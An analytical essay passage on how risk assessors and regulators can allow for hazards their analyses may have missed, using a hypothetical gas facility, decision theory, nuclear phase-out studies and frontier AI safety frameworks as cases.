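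All three methods also describe the system as it was during the search. Fixing a defect can make it possible to run code that nobody could run before, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat their estimate as a snapshot to recalculate as new reports arrive. If the company only partly fills the gas tank in its first year, a year without trouble is evidence about a partly filled tank. When NASA changed how it applied foam, earlier Shuttle flights became a poor guide to later ones.

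### What a search that finds nothing new shows

A thorough search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a pathway was omitted. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the search was to find a missing pathway if there was one.

Suppose there is an even chance that the facility's first team missed an important pathway. The company hires a second team that would have an 80% chance of finding it, and this team finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the first team missed something is now

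(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If a missed pathway still has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a large release, the omitted risk falls from 5 in a million per year to about 1.7 in a million. It would fall further if the second team was best at finding the most probable pathways, because the pathways still missed would then carry less risk on average.

A third search of the same quality would lower the 17% to about 4%, but only if its chance of success did not depend on what the second team had missed. If the second team's 20% chance of failure came entirely from a gap in its training, and every later team had the same gap, the probability would stay at 17% however many teams the company hired.

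The 80% figure is as important as the search result. If the second team's real chance of finding a missing pathway was 40%, the probability of an omission falls only to 38%. One way to measure this chance is to plant faults and see how many the team finds, as the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in 1972. But according to Briand and colleagues, other software researchers have objected that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. A company that tested its hazard teams this way would probably overestimate how much they could find, and so put too much trust in a search that found nothing.

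## When a possible omission justifies extra caution

An allowance for missed pathways raised the estimate for the gas facility from 1 to 6 in a million per year. A regulator who accepts the higher figure can still decide in the ordinary way, by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and comparing the total with the benefits. But many advocates of precautionary rules think people should sometimes refuse a project, or pay for extra protection, even when the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected losses.

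Evidence that reviews often miss dangerous pathways can justify a higher risk estimate. A stricter decision rule also needs a reason why expected loss is a poor guide, such as that nobody can estimate the probabilities or that nobody could recover from the harm.

### When a higher estimate is enough

Suppose a large release would kill 200,000 people and the regulator values each life at $10 million, so the harm would be $2 trillion. At the modelled risk of 1 in a million a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year. The omitted risk of 5 in a million adds $10 million, bringing the total to $12 million. If the facility brings benefits of $8 million a year after its other costs, it looks worth building only when the omitted risk is ignored. The regulator could therefore refuse the licence without appealing to any precautionary principle.

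The facility would still meet the regulator's limit of 10 in a million per year. Such a limit does not depend on the size of the harm, so a project can meet it and still cost more than it is worth. For a store whose worst accident would cost $2 million, the same omitted risk would add only $10 a year to the expected loss.

The calculation is less helpful when the omitted risk is very uncertain. With benefits of $8 million a year, the facility breaks even at a total risk of 4 in a million a year. If an assessor can say only that the omitted risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss from missed pathways is between $200,000 and $200 million a year. The regulator could then apply a stricter rule or ask the company to search further.

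### How long to keep searching

Suppose each further round of hazard identification costs $2 million and lets the company find and fix half of the remaining omitted risk. The table shows the expected loss each round avoids if the facility runs for one year or for 40 years.

| Round | Omitted risk left, per million per year | Loss avoided over 1 year | Loss avoided over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
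| 1 | 2.5 | $5 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 1.25 | $2.5 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.63 | $1.25 million | $50 million |
| 4 | 0.31 | $630,000 | $25 million |
| 5 | 0.16 | $310,000 | $12.5 million |
| 6 | 0.08 | $160,000 | $6.3 million |
| 7 | 0.04 | $80,000 | $3.1 million |
| 8 | 0.02 | $40,000 | $1.6 million |

Over a single year of operation, only the first two rounds pay for themselves. Over 40 years, the first seven do. If the company discounts future losses at 5% a year, the expected loss from missed pathways over 40 years falls from $400 million to about $172 million, and only the first six rounds pay for themselves.

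In general, if H is the harm, U the omitted risk per year, T the number of years and c the cost of a round, round k is worth its cost when

H × U × T / 2ᵏ > c.

Doubling the harm, the omitted risk or the operating life therefore justifies only one more round. This makes the decision to keep searching less sensitive to errors in U than the decision to build. Over 40 years, five rounds are worthwhile if the omitted risk is 1 in a million, and eight are worthwhile if it is 10 in a million. An assessor who can't choose between these two risk estimates can still be confident that the company should start with five rounds.

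The assumption that each round removes half of what is left may be wrong. A second team with the same training might find almost nothing new, so the company may do better to change the method, as the Danish distillation team did when it went through the operating procedure step by step. The assessor should also revise the estimate after each round.

Finding a pathway also doesn't make it safe. If fixing the pathways found in the first round cost another $10 million, that round would no longer be worth the total cost for a facility that ran for one year, though it would still easily be worth it for one that ran for 40 years.

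### A rule against unfavourable surprises

A team that assumes its list of hazards is complete would put the omitted risk at zero, so it would see no value in searching for more pathways. This problem is central to *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, in which Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks will make poorly understood projects look better than they are. A precautionary rule can offset this bias.

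In their model, an official can approve a project, reject it, or pay for a study before deciding. She doesn't know that the project might involve a hazard that would make an accident much worse. Suppose the project brings $10 million and has a 20% chance of an accident that costs $20 million. There is also a 25% chance that the hidden hazard is present, which would raise the cost of an accident to $200 million. A $1 million study would reveal it.

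| Choice | Average result, going by the official's list | Average result, including the hidden hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | +$6 million | −$3 million |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless the hazard is present | +$5 million | +$3.5 million |

Going by her list, the study would be a waste of $1 million. It is actually the best choice.

Grant and Quiggin first consider a strong form of the precautionary principle, which excludes every option open to unfavourable surprises if a secure option exists. The official would then reject the project, which is better than approving it blindly. But the strong form also excludes the study, because if the study revealed the hazard, she would reject the project and be $1 million worse off than if she had rejected it at the start. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse for a principle of caution to discourage people from learning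 about a danger.

They therefore propose a modified form, which permits a risky option if it comes with a fallback that limits the loss to a known amount. Here the fallback is to reject the project after the study, at a cost of $1 million. They prove that the modified form does better on average than the strong form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not, because they count something as a fallback only if it costs less than the expected gain without a surprise. The official would gain $5 million on average without a surprise and lose $1 million with one, so the study would be worth doing even if the chance of a surprise were 80%.

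This argument requires a secure option, one whose results don't depend on unknown events. Refusing to build the gas facility might not be secure if the company would otherwise keep moving the gas through the city by lorry. The decision-maker also needs to have met unfavourable surprises in similar decisions. Rejecting the project is an improvement only if approving it would have turned out worse on average. She can't check this in advance, because the answer depends on a hazard she doesn't know about. Grant and Quiggin accept this and suggest judging the rule by how well it has worked in similar cases.

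Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, later derived the rule from axioms about preferences, one of which shows how strict it is. That axiom ranks any option open to an unforeseen bad surprise below the certainty of the worst foreseen outcome, however unlikely the surprise. At the gas facility, the worst foreseen outcome is the release itself, so an emergency repair with a slight chance of going wrong in some unforeseen way would rank below letting the release happen. The model avoids this result if the decision-maker can treat the surprise as negligible, but she would then have to judge how likely an unknown event is, and the rule was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

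The argument is more persuasive when one party gains from a project and others bear the harm. Grant and Quiggin also model a company proposing a project and a regulator deciding whether to allow it. If the regulator approves any project with no known serious hazard, the company has no reason to pay for a study, because the study could only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects any project without a study, a company that expects to pass will pay for one as long as approval is worth more than the study costs. The precautionary principle then puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the project, which is also how the 1998 Wingspread Conference on environmental policy described it.

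The gas company has the same incentive to avoid searching. If it is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, however much a release costs everyone else. Its expected loss from missed pathways is $25,000 a year, or $1 million over 40 years. Even the first round of searching, at $2 million, would cost the company more than it saved, although seven rounds would be worth their cost to society. A regulator can correct this by requiring the search, and the ordinary calculation of expected loss is enough to justify that requirement.

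### Rules for the worst outcomes

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defended a stricter rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Since maximin ignores probabilities, someone who always followed it would refuse many sensible risks. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions he took from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that people can't block a project by inventing a disaster.

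A missed pathway at the gas facility could meet the last of these conditions even though nobody can describe it, because the tank holds enough gas to kill many thousands of people. The condition that the gains matter little might hold if the gas only adds to the company's profit, but it fails if the city needs the gas to disinfect its drinking water, since doing without it could also lead to deaths.

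The condition about probabilities can stop holding as evidence improves. When the omitted risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a regulator might reasonably say that there is no usable probability. If further searches narrowed the range to 1 to 5 in a million, the regulator would struggle to justify ignoring these figures. Gardiner's rule therefore suits the early stages of an unfamiliar project better than a plant that engineers have studied for decades.

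The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes broad precautionary principles, but *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends a narrow one for catastrophes. Sunstein argued that regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic risks even when their probability is low. One reason is that, besides killing people, a disaster can damage the institutions and economy that survivors depend on. Another is that insuring against a catastrophe can be reasonable even though insurance normally costs more than the expected loss. Sunstein also wanted regulators to consider the cost of each precaution and any new risks it creates.

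Only part of this argument requires a stricter rule. If a release would also overwhelm the city's hospitals and ruin its economy, $2 trillion was too low a figure for the harm, and the regulator should correct it. Whether to pay more than the corrected expected loss to prevent a release is a separate choice. If the regulator counts each dollar of catastrophic loss as three, the omitted risk counts as $30 million a year, and a third round of searching becomes worthwhile for a facility that runs for one year. The argument supports a premium, but it doesn't determine whether the multiplier should be 1.2, 3 or 10.

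In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues gave a different reason to reject expected loss. They were concerned with ruin, meaning harm so complete that recovery is impossible. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance each year of increasing a fortune by 10% and a 1% chance of destroying it. The fortune grows by 8.9% a year on average, so the gamble looks excellent. But someone who repeats it every year has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin for 100 years, and less than a 1% chance for 500 years. The average keeps growing only because the shrinking number of gamblers who avoid ruin become enormously rich.

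Taleb and colleagues reserved their principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible global ruin. They applied it to genetically modified crops, but thought ordinary risk management could handle small-scale nuclear power, as long as the danger stayed local. The gas facility does not meet this standard. A release would be terrible for one city, but the rest of the country could recover and help the survivors.

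The argument also depends on people continuing to take the risk and on its probability not falling quickly. At 6 in a million per year, the chance of a disaster is about 0.02% over 40 years and 45% over 100,000 years. If people learned enough to halve the risk each year, the total over all future years would never exceed 12 in a million. Ruin becomes practically certain only if the risk stays high enough for long enough, so extra caution about a brief exposure to a small risk needs a different justification.

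### Keeping options open

Caution can also be worthwhile because people may learn more before they commit themselves. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible development has an extra disadvantage when better information may arrive later, because someone who builds now can't use that information to decide whether to build.

Suppose the gas facility would bring $100 million over its life if its design is sound. There is a 10% chance that the design contains an unknown pathway, which would add a 3 in 10,000 chance of a release over the facility's life. With $2 trillion at stake, that is an expected loss of $600 million. Building now is therefore worth $40 million on average:

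0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (100 − 600) = 40.

Now suppose the company could spend a year and $10 million on a trial that would reveal the pathway if it exists. It would build only if the trial found nothing, so its average result would be

0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

Running the trial before deciding is worth $40 million more than building at once, even after the cost of the trial. If the trial couldn't reveal the pathway, the delay would reduce the average result from $40 million to $30 million. Waiting is therefore useful only if it produces information that someone would act on. Waiting is also less valuable when the first decision is easy to undo. A company that could spot the problem in operation and close the facility before any harm occurred would lose little by building first.

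The company can reason this way without adopting a stricter rule, because it is still choosing the option with the best average result. Grant and Quiggin note that in 2000 Gollier, Jullien and Treich interpreted the precautionary principle this way. On that view, the principle corrects the common mistake of comparing "build" with "never build" and leaving out "find out more and then decide".

### Measures that don't depend on knowing the pathway

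Under the guidance Drouin and colleagues wrote for the NRC, a plant owner can deal with a known omission by modelling it, showing that its effect is negligible, or changing the proposal so that the missing part no longer matters. For example, a model that leaves out accidents during shutdown may be good enough if the proposed change affects the reactor only at full power.

For failures nobody has recognised, they rely on defence in depth (several layers of protection, so safety does not depend on any one of them), safety margins, and monitoring the plant after the change. The monitoring should reveal worsening performance early enough for staff to respond.

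NRC staff scrutinize a proposal more the closer its modelled risk is to the limit. If the risk is at least about ten times lower than the limit, they generally don't audit the model. If it is close to the limit, they probably will, and they expect the owner to have added protective measures. If it is clearly above the limit, they usually reject the proposal unless it reduces the plant's overall risk. Under the same scheme, with a limit of 10 in a million, the gas facility's published estimate of 1 in a million would get the lightest review, and the corrected estimate of 6 in a million would get a closer one. A team that misses pathways may therefore face fewer questions. NRC staff partly guard against this by checking whether the model covers everything the decision requires, but that check works best for gaps they already know about.

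A safety margin like NASA's allows for omitted risk but doesn't reduce it, because the company could meet a stricter limit by improving its defences against only the four listed pathways.

A second containment that stopped nine in ten releases, whatever their cause, would avoid an expected loss of $9 million a year from missed pathways, or $360 million over 40 years. It would also make further searching less valuable, so only four rounds, instead of seven, would be worth their cost over 40 years. The benefit would be smaller if one event could break both containments. If a tenth of the omitted risk came from events, such as explosions, that would always destroy both, the omitted risk would fall only to 0.95 in a million instead of 0.5 in a million.

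The company could also limit how much gas it stores while the design is new. If it filled the tank to a tenth of its capacity in the first year, and the harm was proportional to the amount of gas, the expected loss from missed pathways that year would fall from $10 million to $1 million. But some faults may appear only when the tank is full and its walls are under the greatest load. The company should therefore increase the amount in steps and inspect the tank at each one.

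Monitoring can reveal a problem that nobody predicted. A gas detector, for example, responds to a leak whatever caused it. Suppose half the omitted risk comes from pathways that begin with a small leak, and staff who noticed the leak would prevent a disaster four times out of five. Detectors would then reduce the omitted risk by 40%, which is worth $4 million a year. But staff need enough time to act. If a small leak typically becomes a large one within a day and the tank takes three days to empty, staff may be unable to prevent the disaster even with a warning. A larger drain that could empty the tank in 12 hours would make the same detector much more useful.

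Being able to reverse a decision is therefore most useful when people can also tell that something is going wrong. An operator with an excellent drain but no detectors might not know when to use it. Some actions can't be reversed. The conservationists who released moths to destroy the prickly pear in Australia could not have recalled them if they had started eating crops. Monitoring afterwards helps little in such cases, so most of the effort has to go into searching for hazards and running small, contained trials beforehand.

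These measures differ in how much their justification depends on the risk estimate. A second containment would help against many kinds of release whether the omitted risk is 1 or 10 in a million, but whether it is worth $100 million depends on that figure. At 1 in a million, the containment would avoid about $72 million of expected loss from missed pathways over 40 years, and at 10 in a million about $720 million. Cheap measures such as detectors are easier to justify because their expected savings exceed their cost across almost the whole range of estimates.

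### Finding unknown risks in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have less experience of accidents than reactor or chemical engineers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies using standards adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored between 0 and 10% on identifying unknown risks. Most companies listed two to four areas of concern, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none committed to a process for finding new ones. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more or less than their policies require.

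*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that existing techniques deal poorly with complex interactions and unknown risks. It warns that lists of AI risks can seem more complete than they are, and that databases of past incidents over-represent events that attracted publicity. Many safeguards are too new to have a long record of use, so it is hard to know how much protection several layers of them would give.

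Some developers plan to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that current proposals rely too heavily on tests finding no dangerous behaviour before release. Aerospace engineers must also show that they reduced the risks at each stage of design, because an aircraft can pass its tests and still have faults that the tests could not reveal.

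Anthropic's score may be out of date because the company replaced its policy in February 2026. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published policies, but the fines give developers little reason to look for unknown risks if their policies never promised to. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed identifying unprecedented events as one of the field's unsolved problems.

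## Limits of precautionary reasoning from possible omissions

Refusing to license the gas facility could cause harms that nobody has listed, and so could building it. Building it could also have unlisted benefits. Some critics of precaution therefore argue that possible omissions are no reason to favour either choice.

### Unlisted harms on both sides

A regulator needs to know how the risks of the options differ. Suppose that without the facility, lorries would keep bringing the gas into the city, and that known kinds of lorry accident would kill an average of 0.5 people a year. A large release from the facility would kill 200,000 people, so its modelled risk of 1 in a million a year amounts to an average of 0.2 deaths a year, which makes the facility look safer than the lorries. Adding the omitted risk of 5 in a million raises the facility's average to 1.2 deaths a year and makes the lorries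 look safer. But this corrects only the facility's estimate. If unlisted lorry accidents would kill an average of one more person a year, the lorries' total is 1.5 and the facility is safer again.

As an extreme case of this problem, Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They argued that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. The expected losses then balance, and people can decide for ordinary reasons.

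The losses don't balance so neatly at the facility. The tank holds enough toxic gas to kill a large part of the city, so it is clear how a missing pathway would end, even though nobody can describe how it would begin, whereas the pencil disaster is so undefined that nobody can describe even its last step.

The amount of gas matters too. If a lorry carries enough to kill at most 500 people, its unlisted accidents would have to be at least 400 times as frequent as the tank's to kill as many people over time. Lorries also have a long record. Suppose 500 cities receive gas by road, and each has an unlisted kind of accident that kills 50 people once every 50 years. There would be about ten such accidents a year across the 500 cities, and people would have noticed. The allowance for unlisted lorry accidents should therefore be small, but the same argument doesn't apply to the tank, because the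 first facility of its type has no such record.

Refusing the licence is also reversible, because the regulator could grant it next year, but nobody could undo a release. This argument is weaker when delay itself does permanent damage. For example, a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight could have unlisted effects, but so could letting the planet warm. Both are unfamiliar, global and hard to reverse, so possible omissions alone don't show which is safer.

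In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished cases like the pencil from cases where people have specific but conflicting reasons to expect good and bad effects. In the second kind of case, it would be arbitrary to assume that the unknown effects cancel. If the omitted risk on each side could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, the risk on either side could be up to 1,000 times the risk on the other.

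Analysts should treat unlisted benefits similarly. Engineers who built the first lasers did not foresee eye surgery or barcode scanners, so a ban on a whole new technology may prevent more benefits than anyone can list. A new way to store a familiar gas is less likely to have such unforeseen benefits, and they would have to be very valuable to offset the chance of 200,000 deaths.

### Deaths linked to closing reactors

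After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped its nuclear power plants, and Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors within months. Economists have since estimated how many deaths these shutdowns caused.

After the Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people used less energy in response and that more of them died during very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident, though this claim is not in the abstract of a later version.

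The comparison doesn't show whether Japan should have kept its plants open. The benefit of closing them was a lower risk of future accidents, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against that reduction in risk, not against the accident that had already happened. The government might also have avoided some of the deaths from cold by helping people pay for heating.

The German evidence is more detailed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2017 covering demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the nuclear closures. On average, the closures reduced nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3.

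Jarvis and colleagues estimated the deaths by combining the extra pollution from each plant with earlier estimates of how such pollution affects health. They concluded that the closures caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. Valued at $7.9 million each, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year. A second method, based on air monitors near the plants, gave about 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion. It covered fewer pollutants and only people within 20 km of a fossil-fuel plant, about 7.5% of the population, so Jarvis and colleagues preferred the higher figure.

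The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), lowered the estimated total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Other estimates differ even more. Pineda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 total avoidable deaths, while WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000. WePlanet, a campaign group, assumes that coal supplied 98% of the replacement power up to 2023. In Jarvis and colleagues' model, hard coal replaced only 54% of the lost nuclear output.

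All these figures depend on what Germany would have done if it had kept the reactors. After deciding to close them, the government raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. If the closures sped up investment in wind and solar power, some of the added clean electricity is a benefit of closing them. In one test, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that without the closures Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power, even allowing for faster investment in renewables. Hennicke (2024), in *Atomstromsystem bremst sozial-ökologische Transformation*, argues more broadly that nuclear power itself slows the move to a climate-neutral economy. If so, the closures may look better over several decades than in their first few years.

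The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330–750 billion over 40 years. If an accident in Germany would cost $750 billion, closing eight reactors at a cost of $12 billion a year would break even only if each reactor had about a 1 in 500 chance of an accident per year. Reactors worldwide have had about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years. That rate already includes accidents that happened in ways assessments missed, so it needs no separate allowance for omissions.

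The conclusion is less secure at the lowest published cost, €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) a year, where the break-even risk is about 1 in 1,800. That is still almost three times the historical rate, but three core melts are too few to rule out a risk that high. If the government also gave each dollar of catastrophic loss triple weight, the closures would roughly break even at the historical rate. An accident near a large German city might also cost more than Fukushima did.

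These studies are good evidence that a precaution can cause deaths, but they don't establish whether every closure was a mistake. The harm was foreseeable, since doctors already knew that air pollution from coal kills people. A government that compared the risks on both sides might have closed coal plants first.

### Rules that forbid every option

Some precautionary principles are impossible to follow, even for someone who compares the risks of an activity with the risks of preventing it. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined the rule that people should prevent an activity if it might cause a catastrophe, and pointed out that the preventive measure might cause one too. Strict limits on carbon emissions, for example, could conceivably lead to an economic depression, political turmoil and nuclear war. If a bare possibility is enough, the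 rule forbids both the emissions and the limits.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong precautionary principles. He argued that they forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because every option carries some risk. They seem to favor one option only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Someone worried about a nuclear accident may not think about coal smoke, much as people in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to the branches they couldn't see.

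At the gas facility, a rule against anything that might kill 10,000 people would forbid building the tank. If the city needs the gas to disinfect its drinking water, the rule might also forbid refusing the licence, since untreated water could cause an epidemic.

Daniel Steel defended a more limited principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In his account, a precautionary rule must specify how serious a harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed, and how people should respond. The response must also be proportional to the threat, so the rule must not forbid the measure it recommends (consistency). If several measures pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones (efficiency).

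Suppose the regulator's rule applies only to options that have a scientifically plausible way of killing 10,000 people. The tank meets this condition, while a lorry that can kill at most 500 people does not. If lorries can supply enough gas for the water, the regulator can consistently refuse the tank and keep the lorries. If they can't, the regulator could look for another measure, such as several small tanks far enough apart that one event could not release all the gas.

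Precaution therefore does not always lead to paralysis, but the regulator still has to choose the rule's conditions. With a limit of 400 deaths instead of 10,000, the rule would forbid the lorries too. Someone who wants a particular result could adjust the conditions to get it. To prevent this, the regulator should set the conditions before looking at the options and apply the same ones to other projects.

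The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different problem in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that a set of basic conditions on rational choice conflicts with the rule that, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should choose the one less likely to do so. One of the conditions, called the Archimedean condition, requires some willingness to trade a small change in the chance of a fatal outcome against a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

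Suppose an extra valve would lower the facility's total risk from 6 to 5.999 in a million per year, but cost $1 billion a year. If an accident would cause a $2 trillion loss, the valve would reduce the expected loss by only $2,000 a year. Peterson's rule would still require the company to fit it, however much good the money could do elsewhere.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson's rule does not capture what precautionary principles require. He also questioned whether people can always trade a fatal outcome against ordinary ones. Steel's version avoids the most direct conflict because it doesn't rank options only by their chance of disaster. But anyone who refuses every trade between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods would still have to buy the valve. A defensible rule can weight such risks heavily, but not infinitely.

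### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A person who accepts such trades can still be exploited if the possible harm has no upper limit. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you think there is a 1 in a billion chance that the threat is real, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 deaths. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can offset this by threatening more people. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version of it in a 2009 paper of that name.

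An appeal to omissions can work in the same way. Nobody can prove that a project has no unknown pathway to human extinction, so a critic can always name a harm large enough to outweigh the benefits. The gas facility is different because the amount of gas in its tank limits the harm. The expected loss from missed pathways is therefore large but does not outweigh every other consideration.

One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man has roughly that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the same approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

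Whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how the risk is described. At 6 in a million per year, the facility's risk is below Buffon's threshold. Over 40 years, it adds up to about 1 in 4,200, which is above it. If 500 similar facilities ran for 40 years, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one disaster, yet under the threshold each owner could ignore the risk every year. Dividing the omitted risk among enough separate pathways would also bring each pathway's risk below any threshold.

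Ignoring small probabilities would also make cheap precautions look worthless. A gas detector might cost almost nothing and cut a risk from 6 in a million to 4 in a million, but Buffon's rule would treat both as zero. Ord and colleagues observe in *Probing the Improbable* that people can correctly estimate probabilities below 1 in a million, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. It would therefore be odd to discard a well-supported probability merely because it is small.

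A much lower threshold, like Monton's, avoids most of these problems in practice. But to use it, an assessor would have to be confident that the probability of an unlisted catastrophe is below 1 in 2 quadrillion. Even a small chance that the assessor's reasoning is wrong makes that confidence hard to justify.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023) that every way of weighing such prospects has some implication that is hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one for 100 years that is 99.9% as likely to work as the previous one, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹. The person must either accept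 trading the first ticket for the last, refuse some swap that offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk, or give up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

No threshold is generally agreed, but many practical disputes do not require one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable in general, but argues that it is irrelevant to catastrophic risks from AI because the probabilities people claim for them are very far from tiny.

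Price compares the AI debate with the launch of Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted to wait until April. According to Price, NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The warning differed from a mugger's threat because it came from people who had designed the part and could explain how it would fail.

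Price's reply depends on whether such estimates deserve to be taken seriously. He points out that many leading AI researchers share the concern, but acknowledges that others reject it. A high claimed probability does not prove that the risk is high, but someone who calls the risk tiny also needs an argument. The reply does not cover appeals to an unknown harm when the only reason for concern is that somebody might have overlooked something, because no expert can then say that the probability is far from tiny.

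### Caution that responds to evidence

Any investigation might have missed something. A regulator who refuses a project for that reason alone would refuse it no matter how many searches were done or what they found, so searching would be pointless.

The amount of caution should instead depend on how likely a serious omission still is. At the facility, the second team searched and found nothing, which lowered that chance from 50% to about 17%. If the regulator was demanding extra protection only because of the 50% chance, it should now demand less.

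Trouble-free operation is much weaker evidence of safety than people often assume. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the facility has a hidden pathway that causes a disaster once in 100,000 years on average. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that the pathway exists falls only to 49.99%. Even if 500 facilities of the same design all ran for 40 years without a disaster, it would fall only to 45%. A good search for hazards in the first month can therefore justify a greater relaxation of precautions than decades without an accident.

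Smaller accidents are more informative because they are more common. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model's predictions of minor disasters against how often they happen. Suppose the facility's assessment predicts one small leak every two years. If that is right, the chance of four or more leaks in the first year is about 1 in 570. If staff record four that year, the team has probably missed something or set a probability too low, and the regulator should become more cautious even though nobody was hurt. If the leaks match the prediction for several years, the regulator has some reason to trust the model, though mainly for the pathways that begin with a small leak.

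Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger, with each team repeatedly criticising the other's work. This is useful because both supporters and opponents of a project can be biased. A company that wants to build may stop looking for hazards too soon, while an opponent who expects danger may treat any gap in the safety argument as proof that the danger is real. If a capable red team fails to find a serious pathway to harm, that should lower the risk estimate somewhat.

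A regulator can keep caution responsive to evidence by stating in advance which findings would change its decision. For example, if the company fills the tank in steps, the regulator could say which inspection results would allow the next step and which would require the company to remove gas. Without such conditions, opponents can keep asking for one more study, and the company can commission weak searches until it has enough reports of no hazards.

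Price argues that when a mistake could be catastrophic, people who want to dismiss the danger should face a heavier burden of proof. That is reasonable as long as they can meet it. They cannot prove that a list of hazards omits nothing, but they can arrange an independent search with a good chance of finding serious pathways to harm. Some projects may still fail to meet the burden because no test could show whether an irreversible disaster is likely. The reason to refuse those projects is that the evidence is poor and the potential harm severe, not that every list of hazards might be incomplete.

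### Counting the same doubt twice

An assessment can also be too cautious if it allows for the same uncertainty more than once. The facility's modelled risk is 1 in a million per year, and the regulator's limit is 10 in a million. If the assessor adds the omitted risk, the estimate rises to 6 in a million and the facility passes. It also passes if the regulator instead applies a margin of 4, which lowers the highest acceptable modelled risk to 2 in a million. But if the assessor raises the estimate and the regulator also lowers the limit, the facility fails, although nobody has found new evidence of danger.

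This can easily happen when different people add the allowances. An engineer might choose pessimistic failure probabilities, a consultant might add omitted risk, and a regulator might then apply a margin and a strict decision rule without knowing what the others did.

Pessimistic inputs alone can greatly increase a risk estimate. In the overfilling pathway, suppose the engineer triples the failure probabilities of the alarm, the shut-off and the outer containment. Since the calculation multiplies them, the estimated risk from overfilling rises 27-fold, from 0.4 to 10.8 in a million. If each true value has a 5% chance of being that high, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are that high is 1 in 8,000.

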